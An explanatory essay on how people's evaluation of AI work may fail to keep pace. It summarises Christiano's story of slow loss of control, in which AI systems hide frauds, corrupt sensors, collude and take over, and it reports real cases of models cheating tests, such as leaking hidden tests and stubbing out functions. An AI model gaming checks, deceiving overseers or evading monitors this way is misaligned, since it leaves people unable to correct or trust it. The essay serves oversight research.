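The agencies that rated mortgage securities were much like an AI checker that has done well on problems with known answers and then has to judge something new. They had earned their reputation on company bonds, and that record gave little indication of how well they would rate CDOs. The second-round pools also resemble research that builds on other unchecked research, where an error too small to matter in one study can undermine a conclusion that rests on many.

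The comparison with Oz is weaker because Oz knows the risk he is taking. Investors can demand an explanation from him, and a court can order him to hand over his records. An AI system may produce a defect that nobody knows about, and its account of its work may also be wrong. But many people in finance didn't know the risk either. S&P said after the crisis that it regretted not foreseeing the speed and extent of the housing downturn, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. The rating agencies are a better model than Oz for an AI system that makes honest mistakes, though Oz is the better model for one that has learned to get past a check.

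People who delegate work to AI have advantages over Oz's investors, who couldn't stage a market crash to see how his fund would do. Developers can give an AI system the same task a thousand times, change the conditions, and plant defects to see whether it notices them. They can also read its code if they have the time and skill, whereas hedge funds often kept their strategies secret.

Financial losses are easier to recognise than flaws in research or software. A bond misses a payment and a collapsed fund can't keep reporting gains, so everyone could eventually see which investments had failed. A flawed study or an insecure program may cause harm for years without anybody tracing the cause. The financial crisis forced people to stop trusting credit ratings, but there may be no similar crisis for work whose failures nobody counts.

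Finance also had central banks to step in, and Rajan credited them with limiting the damage from the crash of 1987, the panic of 1998 and the fall in share prices in 2000–2001. They could lend money to a market in trouble without understanding every security in it, but someone repairing a failed AI-written system needs to know how it works or have an older version to return to.

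## How could failed evaluation lead to a slow loss of control?

People could slowly lose control if they kept correcting AI systems based on their visible results, until the systems could keep those results looking good regardless of what was really happening. The early steps resemble things that have already happened in software and research, but the later ones require AI systems to run far more of the economy than they do now.

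In a *slow-failure scenario*, people gradually lose control of AI while the indicators they watch stay good. They never get a clear signal that something is wrong, as investors did in 2008 when borrowers stopped paying and the investors learned that their ratings were wrong. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes one such scenario, in which failed evaluation drives the loss of control from start to finish.

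In Christiano's story, the alignment problem is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected, so the story isn't a forecast. He saw perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of things going at least that far in each of those directions. He also assumed that AI systems learn to pursue what their training rewards, which is making things look good to people, rather than some unrelated goal. He told a reader that this assumption was one of the least realistic parts of the story.

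### When nobody can judge the plans

At first, AI systems help to run factories, shipping and investment funds, and people still roughly understand the boom that follows. Then people can no longer judge the systems' proposals. An engineer can't tell why one robot design is better than another, or whether a factory has given up too much robustness to save money. An investor can't assess the case for buying a company, because it rests on strange predictions about the economy over the next six months. So people rely on the results they can see, such as whether the goods sell, shareholders get paid and the money in their accounts grows.

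In this scenario, people fail to properly evaluate a plan before anyone acts on it. For that to happen across an economy, AI would have to propose most of the important decisions, and people who insisted on understanding each one would have to lose out to people who didn't.

By December 2026, software had moved some way in this direction. Bun's million new lines went into use largely because they passed their tests, and at the company that doubled its output, about a third of changes had no human reviewer. But programmers could have read that code with enough time, whereas in the story more time wouldn't help. The story is closer to the case of the specialist who couldn't follow AI-written mathematics on one of his own favourite problems.

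Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why trial and error favours whatever people can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. One reader asked why AI would make this worse, since organisations already pursue what is easy to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way.

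### The first frauds come to light

Three failures happen early in the story. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while false messages from the city make everything look fine.

In each case, the result looks good when people first measure it. They respond with sensible repairs that work, such as penalising the adviser if a fraud comes to light later, using the corrected audit figures and watching the city by satellite.

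People have noticed real AI systems doing similar things on a small scale. The agents that translated Bun replaced some functions with empty stand-ins to satisfy the compiler, and a model taking a coding benchmark looked up many of the answers.

### Why does each repair hide the next failure?

In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared such an AI system to an employee who cares only about performance reviews but can still do a lot of good work. If he fools his manager one week and she finds out the next, she can start judging him on how his work looks after a month. That stops every trick she has caught so far, but the remaining tricks all take longer than a month to discover.

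Suppose an AI adviser has 100 dishonest ways to produce a good annual report. People would discover 60 of them within a year, another 30 within five years, and the last 10 later or never. The table shows what happens as training penalises frauds over a longer period.

| Training penalises frauds that come to light | Schemes that still pay | Of these, schemes that come to light within five years |
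|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 90 |
| Within one year | 40 | 30 |
| Within five years | 10 | 0 |

The repairs help, because 90 of the 100 schemes no longer pay. But the client won't discover any of the other ten within five years. If the adviser uses those ten more often in place of the others, the client could lose as much as before without ever hearing of a fraud.

An adviser that has become honest would have the same clean five-year record. Christiano described these two possibilities in his 2023 talk, using the example of an AI system that gets a low score for wrecking a server. Training could teach the system to leave servers alone, or to make sure that nobody marks it down for wrecking one. He didn't know which was more likely. He warned of "overfitting" to the problems people can correct, where a system learns that if it misbehaves, it must do so on a scale that people can't reverse.

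False acceptances became far more common in some experiments that trained models on flawed checks, but not in others.

### Who watches the sensors?

Besides lengthening the reviews, people in the story audit the auditors, record their email and put cameras in their offices. AI systems predict what large numbers of sensors should show, so that any odd reading stands out. Corrupting the link to one camera achieves little when a hundred others cover the same spot.

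This is a strong defence as long as people understand what the sensors measure and the sensors don't all fail together. But as the economy keeps changing, automated factories come to make parts mostly for other automated factories, and machines build, install and read the sensors. Chief executives rely on AI assistants for the talking points that make them sound as if they understand their companies.

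At one point, criminals could use drones to rob and kidnap people, and nobody could trace the owner. New rules succeed in making the attacks traceable, but nobody understands the rules or the surveillance behind them. People know only that they are safe and that there are more cameras and complicated records, so they now judge the law by its results too.

Companies already use AI to monitor AI, as Anthropic does with the records of its agents' activity. Unlike in the story, staff can still read any of those records, though few do. Christiano doesn't think it is bad in itself for AI systems to keep one another in check, and he expects them to do so even if everything goes well. The story continues only if the monitors share the flaw of the systems they monitor and people have no separate way to discover it.

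### When a warning no longer means anything

At first, AI watchdogs explain to people why a development is dangerous, and people act on it. Later, people can't tell a real danger from an invented one. An auditor trained to be sceptical always reports a problem, but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. Another auditor always reports that everything is fine. When people take a factory apart, they find machinery whose purpose they can't work out.

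Suppose a watchdog warns 90 per cent of the time when there is trouble and 5 per cent of the time when there is none. A warning then multiplies the odds of trouble by 18. If the watchdog learns to produce frightening stories and warns 90 per cent of the time in either case, a warning is no evidence of trouble, and people are right to ignore it. To measure these rates, people need cases where they know whether there was trouble, and by this stage they would have to rely on AI systems to find out.

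The AI reviewers of the two machine-written papers on AI research had a mild form of this problem, but the researchers who wrote the original papers could say which objections were fatal.

A reader asked Christiano why an inspecting AI wouldn't expose the others and collect a large reward. He answered that if it could demonstrate the danger in a way people understood, they would train systems to do that. The story therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone points out every catch. The plan might depend on machines whose behaviour people can't predict or practically test. Christiano called this requirement one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his own view.

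### Good reports about a bad world

At the end of Christiano's story, machines disable sensors or insert weaknesses into them, and they replace the training data with data that always shows good results. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. The reports never turn bad, because the systems have spent years learning to prevent bad reports. The systems would be penalized for a small deception once people found out, but not for one that people can never reverse.

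Many systems would have to do this at about the same time. If only one misbehaves, Christiano said, the others can oppose it or alert people. He compared the situation to a coup, which isn't worth attempting alone but may be worth joining if enough others do. A war could lead many systems to act together by making it harder for people to notice and respond to trouble.

Christiano expects the AI systems to compete constantly, like the marketing systems of two burger chains. Even so, if they all aim for favorable reports, they may all do well in a world where the reports are false.

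Nothing like this final stage has happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but people found out. For now, seeing no sign of such a catastrophe is good evidence that none is under way, because people can still visit a factory or withdraw their savings. In the final stage, they would get good news whether or not a catastrophe was under way.

### Why can't people correct it later?

Suppose a new way of auditing factories reports problems in three of 100 factories that passed the old audit. An engineer who understands factories can visit the three and see whether the new audit is right. If only AI systems can assess the factories, people can only compare the two audits' results. The new audit reports more problems, which could mean that it is better at finding them or that it reports problems that don't exist.

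People could plant faults to see which audit finds them, but they can plant only the kinds of fault they can think of. They could also ask an AI system which audit is better, but then they would need a way to check its answer. That leaves them able to confirm a proposal as an improvement only if it improves something they already measure. An audit that reveals an unfamiliar kind of problem would make that measure look worse.

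Christiano made the same point in 2019. People can fix a bad measure while they can still see what is wrong with it. When that gets too hard, they have to find better measures by trial and error too, and they need some simple measure to judge the attempts. In the 2021 story, sensors improve only when people recognise good new ideas for them, and by the end people do this far too slowly.

Noticing the problem might not be enough either. Christiano told Filan that delegation is hard to undo because people may have nothing else as efficient to delegate to, and because the systems doing most of the work could resist. He usually imagines this happening without violence. Someone is very rich on paper, but her orders have no effect, and she can't find out who is responsible.

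### Could AI improve human judgement fast enough?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *What failure looks like*, expected people to solve this problem by default. He thought the essay assumed that human reasoning would stay the same, whereas people could use powerful AI to improve it.

People in the 2021 story have excellent AI tutors and are better educated than ever, but they still fall behind because the automated world changes faster than they can learn. Suppose that what people understand grows by 50 per cent a year while what they would need to understand doubles. After five years, the share they understand has fallen to about a quarter of what it was. If the two rates are swapped, they catch up. People also need to understand only enough to find the places where a serious failure could go unnoticed.

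Nobody has measured either rate for an economy. The experiments on AI-assisted judgement gave mixed results. Christiano's own expectations are closer to Shah's than the story suggests. He told a reader that the story is worse than he expects mainly because the people in it make too little progress on these problems. He guessed that the change from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one would take between three and 30 years. In the story it takes about three, and he thought a slower change would be much less frightening.

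Another reader asked why researchers in the story don't use AI systems to improve alignment, for instance by having them debate each other. Christiano replied that they do, and that the systems in the story were produced by such methods or better ones. The story therefore assumes that these methods would fail, but doesn't show it.

### Would a half-failed world last?

In the same comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that the world could stay half out of control. He argued that if people had AI systems that were fairly well aligned, they would immediately use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future.

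Another commenter, SoerenMind, agreed that the world would end up at one extreme or the other, but saw a gap in the hopeful half of the argument. Partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. That wouldn't matter if people could check the solutions, but if they could, supervising the systems would be fairly easy anyway.

Shulman's objection affects how long the slow phase would last more than whether it could happen. Christiano had already conceded in that discussion that the phase might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year between things going badly wrong and an open takeover. A phase that short would make it harder to notice the problem in time.

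Christiano also wrote there that he expected people, in the median case, to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they failed, he expected AI systems to start corrupting sensors only at a late stage, because most ways of doing so involve steps that a weaker AI could recognise.

### Wouldn't small failures give enough warning?

A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes before it learns to hide them. Donald Hobson, another commenter on the 2019 essay, gave the example of an AI system controlling traffic lights. If nobody has told it that crashes are bad, it has to cause several that are plainly its fault before it learns to cause only crashes that get blamed on someone else. By then, people would probably have shut it down or changed it. He expected failures like these to slow the adoption of AI and to keep any mismatch between AI and human goals fairly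 small.

This argument is good for systems that can learn only from their own mistakes, but weaker for systems that can work out what people would notice. In the 2021 story, the models have seen enough data about fraud to understand the concept, so they can avoid anything people would eventually recognise as fraud.

Christiano thought that if the danger was real, there was a very good chance of compelling demonstrations in the laboratory, along with some strange failures in ordinary use. But he doubted that these warnings would make people stop. He said that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family, he would love people to give up on language models, but he didn't think they would.

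After a warning, people also have to fix the right problem. Suppose an AI system deletes a company's records to hide an error, and the company responds by keeping backups and penalising deletion. These measures are sensible and will reduce the harm from the next deletion, but they don't show whether the system has stopped hiding errors. Christiano told Filan that people may have many measures that each help a little, without knowing which ones address the underlying cause.

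### Do smarter agents leave their employers worse off?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the 2019 essay. Economists have long studied what happens when an employer hires an agent whose work she can't fully observe. The agent can gain extra benefit from what the employer doesn't see, and she gets less than she wanted. Models of this usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the employer's losses in them are modest. Hanson imagined a 12-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and saw no reason to think the child would be worse off with cleverer ones.

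Christiano answered that his argument doesn't depend on unusually large losses. Ordinary losses could give AI systems a growing share of wealth and influence, and the serious harm would come later, when the systems used that wealth and influence. People might be richer than before but have little say over the future.

Hanson's argument is a reason to doubt that more capable agents must be more dangerous. But economists have rarely modelled an employer who understands much less than the agent, and they usually assume that somebody can enforce the contract. The young monarch is safe if she can dismiss a bad adviser and another will tell her the truth. In Christiano's story, she has to ask one adviser about another, and all of them want her to hear good news. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends the same branch of economics for studying AI agents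 that secretly pursue their own goals.

### Can people refuse to use what they can't assess?

People could stop the sequence at its first step by not using AI systems whose work they can't judge. Christiano agreed in his interview with Filan that this is the natural response, but thought it could be very expensive. Companies would have to give up systems that seemed to work well because of a failure nobody had yet seen. Each could also argue that if it held back, someone less careful would go ahead.

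It is easier to hold an AI system back after it has visibly misbehaved, because people can point to an incident. The story depends on AI systems no longer misbehaving visibly. For a long time, people can still shut down the new factories, but no country will do it alone. AI systems show each government convincing forecasts of how far it would fall behind militarily if it stopped and its rivals didn't.

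One reader suggested having AI negotiators broker an international agreement to stop AI development until people understood AI better. Christiano didn't think this was infeasible and said it might be the easiest way to avoid this failure. The reader also wanted AI-designed systems to enforce the agreement, so governments would have to reach it while people could still tell whether those systems worked.

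## How could we measure whether human evaluation is keeping pace?

The most direct test is to give reviewers work with known flaws and see whether they keep finding the same share of them as AI systems improve. That figure isn't enough by itself, because every available indicator can hold steady or improve while people get worse at judging the work. A company would have to track several indicators with different weaknesses and investigate when they diverge.

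| Indicator | How to collect it | Why it can look good while evaluation gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded defects that reviewers find | Plant flaws in real work and count how many reviewers report | The planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones |
| Share of accepted work that a person examined | Use review records | A click on "approve" counts as an examination |
| Review time per unit of work | Track how reviewers spend their hours | People can look at work for a long time without understanding it |
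| Defects found after acceptance, by delay | Record when people accepted the work and when they found the defect | Nobody has found the defects yet |
| Gap between automated scores and expert judgement | Have experts regularly grade work that tests have scored | The gap also closes if experts stop noticing faults |
| Reviewers' confidence against their accuracy | Ask how sure they are about work of known quality | A reviewer can know that she is only guessing |
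| Independent repetition of a random sample | Have another team answer the same question from scratch | Both teams make the same mistake |

### How many defects did the reviewers miss?

Suppose a team plants 20 defects in a program before a review. The reviewers find 12 of them, along with 30 real defects. They found 60 per cent of the planted defects, so if they also found 60 per cent of the real ones, there were about 50 real defects (30 / 0.6), and about 20 were missed. In general, if reviewers find *s* of *S* planted defects and *n* real ones, the estimated number of real defects is *n* × *S*/*s*.

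This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted defects. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36 to 81 per cent, so from 7 to 53 real defects could remain. To have a four in five chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 60 to 50 per cent from one period to the next, a company would need to plant nearly 400 defects in each period.

A larger sample doesn't help if the seeded defects are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose the program contains 50 ordinary defects, of which reviewers find 30, and 25 silent ones that neither the tests nor the reviewers reveal. If all the seeded defects are ordinary, the calculation still gives 20 remaining defects, however many silent ones there are, but the true number is 45.

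Planting subtler defects, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in *Looks Fine to Me*, helps only partly, because whoever plants a defect has to think of it first, and a reviewer might think of it too. It is probably better to use real faults that passed review and were discovered much later, such as the operation that disappeared from Bun because it was inside an assertion.

The seeded defects also need updating, because reviewers learn to recognise old ones and new AI systems make different mistakes. A company could keep one fixed set and add a second based on recent errors. If reviewers' results hold steady on the fixed set but decline on the recent one, the work has probably become harder to judge. If results decline on both, the reviewers may have got worse or have less time.

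*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for deliberate misbehaviour. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate test results in a sealed-off copy of its working environment, then count how many attempts its monitoring caught. This measures how well the company can catch sabotage, but not how often its systems attempt it. A system told to misbehave may also do so differently from one that misbehaves on its own.

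### How much of the work do people examine?

Many companies could measure the reviewed share from records they already have, as He and colleagues did at the company where it fell to 68 per cent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) made a similar count for 2,135 open-source projects, mostly run by AI developers. It compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026, and counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it.

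For changes with no sign of AI use, the review rate stayed at about 80 per cent. It was typically 8 points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The big exception was 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. Their review rate fell from about 50 per cent to less than 30. In projects that were active throughout, it fell to a median of 40 per cent. The researchers could trace AI use in only 17 per cent of changes by the end, so the group with no sign of AI probably includes a lot of AI-written code.

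Review rates also may not show how much attention reviewers give each line of code. In the same projects, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code, and the same number of comments spread over that much code would have lowered the rate to about 35 per cent. Reviewers may be trying as hard as before but giving each line less attention because there is more code to review.

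Review time would be a better measure of attention than comments. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, with a separate category for reviewing AI output. This would miss thinking away from the screen, and employees might object to it. A fall in review time is also ambiguous, because reviewers could be skimming, or an AI assistant could be saving them time without any loss of quality by pointing to the suspicious lines. Seeded defects can help distinguish the two. If reviewers spend half as long on each change and still find the same share of seeded defects, the assistant is probably helping, but if they find a smaller share, they are probably skimming.

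### When do the missed defects turn up?

A company can also learn from defects that reviewers missed but someone found later. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated work, including code, analyses of experiments and monitoring records from training runs. For each item, the company would record the kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with the review, which defects people found and when, and how serious they were. They expect this to take the most effort of their proposals for tracking oversight.

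A fair comparison has to account for the age of the work. In December, code accepted in January will usually have more known defects than code accepted in October, because people have had 11 months to find them instead of two. Counting only the defects found within, say, two months of acceptance corrects for this.

Even then, a fall can mean either that the code is better or that its defects take longer to find. Suppose a company finds 20 defects in 1,000 changes within two months of accepting them in January, and 15 in another 1,000 within two months of accepting them in June. If it finds 20 more in the January changes over the next eight months, and 35 more in the June changes over the same length of time, the June defects took longer to find. But the company learns this only in the following April.

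Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work can also mislead. Teams tend to send their riskiest changes to their most careful reviewers, so carefully reviewed code can have more known defects than unreviewed code. To measure the effect of careful review, a company would have to choose at random which changes receive it. Some defects will still be missing from all these counts, and Chan and colleagues warn that existing procedures may be better at catching human errors than AI ones.

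### Do tests still agree with experts?

METR measured the 24-point gap between the automated grader and the maintainers only once, and could not establish whether it was growing. To find out, someone would have to repeat the measurement with each generation of models, using the same grading rules and including human-written changes for comparison.

The gap could narrow because the tests improved, because the models stopped exploiting them, or because the experts became less able to see what was wrong. To check for the last of these, researchers can mix in old changes that experts once rejected for good reasons. If today's experts accept more of them, their judgement or their standards have slipped.

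Experts' confidence needs checking too. Reviewers are *calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that when they say they are 80 per cent sure, they are right about 80 per cent of the time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were overconfident. A calibrated reviewer can still be of no use. If half the work is sound and she says "50 per cent" about every piece, she is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished any good work from bad. A useful reviewer also has to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

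Both calculations require work of known quality, so asking people how well things are going is a poor substitute. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. METR's earlier research also showed that calibrated answers to such questions are difficult to get.

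### Doing the work again

The most thorough check is to have another team answer the same question without seeing the first answer. Rerunning the original code takes less work but is a much weaker check. The two AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied came with code to reproduce every result, but their conclusions were still unsound.

Repeating all the work would double the effort, so a company would repeat a random sample. The sample size it needs depends on how much of the work is unsound. If a share *r* is unsound, and repeating a piece always reveals whether it is, a sample of *n* pieces includes at least one unsound piece with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits, and it gives the following sample sizes.

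| Share of work that is unsound | Sample for a 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Finding one failure shows only that failures exist. Estimating a failure rate of about 10 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes around 140 repetitions, which may be practical for short programs but hardly for six-month research projects.

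A second review takes less work than a full repetition and also gives an estimate of missed defects, without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 defects and another, working separately, finds 20, with 12 in common. The first found 12 of the second's 20, or 60 per cent, so there are probably about 40 defects in all (24 / 0.6). Together they found 32, so both probably missed about 8. This assumes their errors are independent. If both rely on the same AI assistant, they will tend to find the same defects, and the estimate will be too low.

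### When the measuring tools fail

Even the organisations that specialise in measuring AI are having trouble keeping up. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR treats attempts in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
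|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

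Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes GPT-5.6 couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. All three methods also count undetected cheating as success. METR considered none of the results a robust measurement. The lowest result would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

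METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. The conclusion may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than results from a working test of METR's own would have been.

METR also has too few long tasks, and the cheating made that problem worse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Adding tasks takes a lot of work because skilled people have to do them first to establish how long they take. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person.

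METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that an ordinary pre-release test can't determine whether this has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

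### What does Anthropic's automation index measure?

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype *R&D Automation Index*, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, a person only supervises. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, meaning that this share was at AL4. Mint reports that more than 90 per cent of the work that month was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

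To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic therefore used its own models to make the ratings. The models can process far more records than people could, but two copies of Claude may misread a record in the same way. For instance, both might credit Claude with work that an engineer had largely planned in an unrecorded conversation. Outsiders could test this by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves and comparing the results.

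Even perfect ratings would measure how much people delegate, not how well they evaluate the delegated work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can supervise and approve a task at AL4 without understanding it. If the 26 per cent rose to 60, the index would be the same whether evaluation had kept up or collapsed.

Anthropic also reported that an automated monitor checks every action its agents attempt before they carry it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or at least 21,000 in total. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of the dangerous actions they try. Planted misbehaviour of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would help show which explanation is right.

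### What could outsiders find out?

Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to review, or narrow it by helping with the review. They stress that a company able to oversee its systems may still choose not to because it thinks oversight costs too much. Figures on defects or on AI's part in major decisions could embarrass a company or reveal its plans, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

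Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed people from several organisations and give them access similar to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. They could also read a random sample of approved work or plant defects in it, neither of which is possible with published totals alone.

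Evaluators can see much more evidence than the public. On 5 November, METR published an assessment, based on extensive access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AP (2026) reported the finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, much of which it described as open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine.

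That was still an improvement on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, in which OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Audits required by law would depend less on a company's goodwill. Illinois lawmakers included audits of AI developers in a bill, SB 315. But an auditor who only compares a company's records with its written safety procedures can discover that staff skipped a required review, not that a reviewer approved something he didn't understand. Anthropic and OpenAI are already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard that covers whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand the work, as Bodkin and colleagues note.

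Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose *comprehension audits* to test directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a system and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Together, those people would have to know how it was designed, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They wouldn't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

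Nobody has tried this kind of audit at a leading AI company yet. Staff could cram for the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for access or income might be reluctant to fail anyone. Someone can also explain work well and still have missed its flaw, so the audit would need to be combined with seeded defects or repeated work. It would also need auditors with the expertise to follow the work, and few people outside the AI companies have it.
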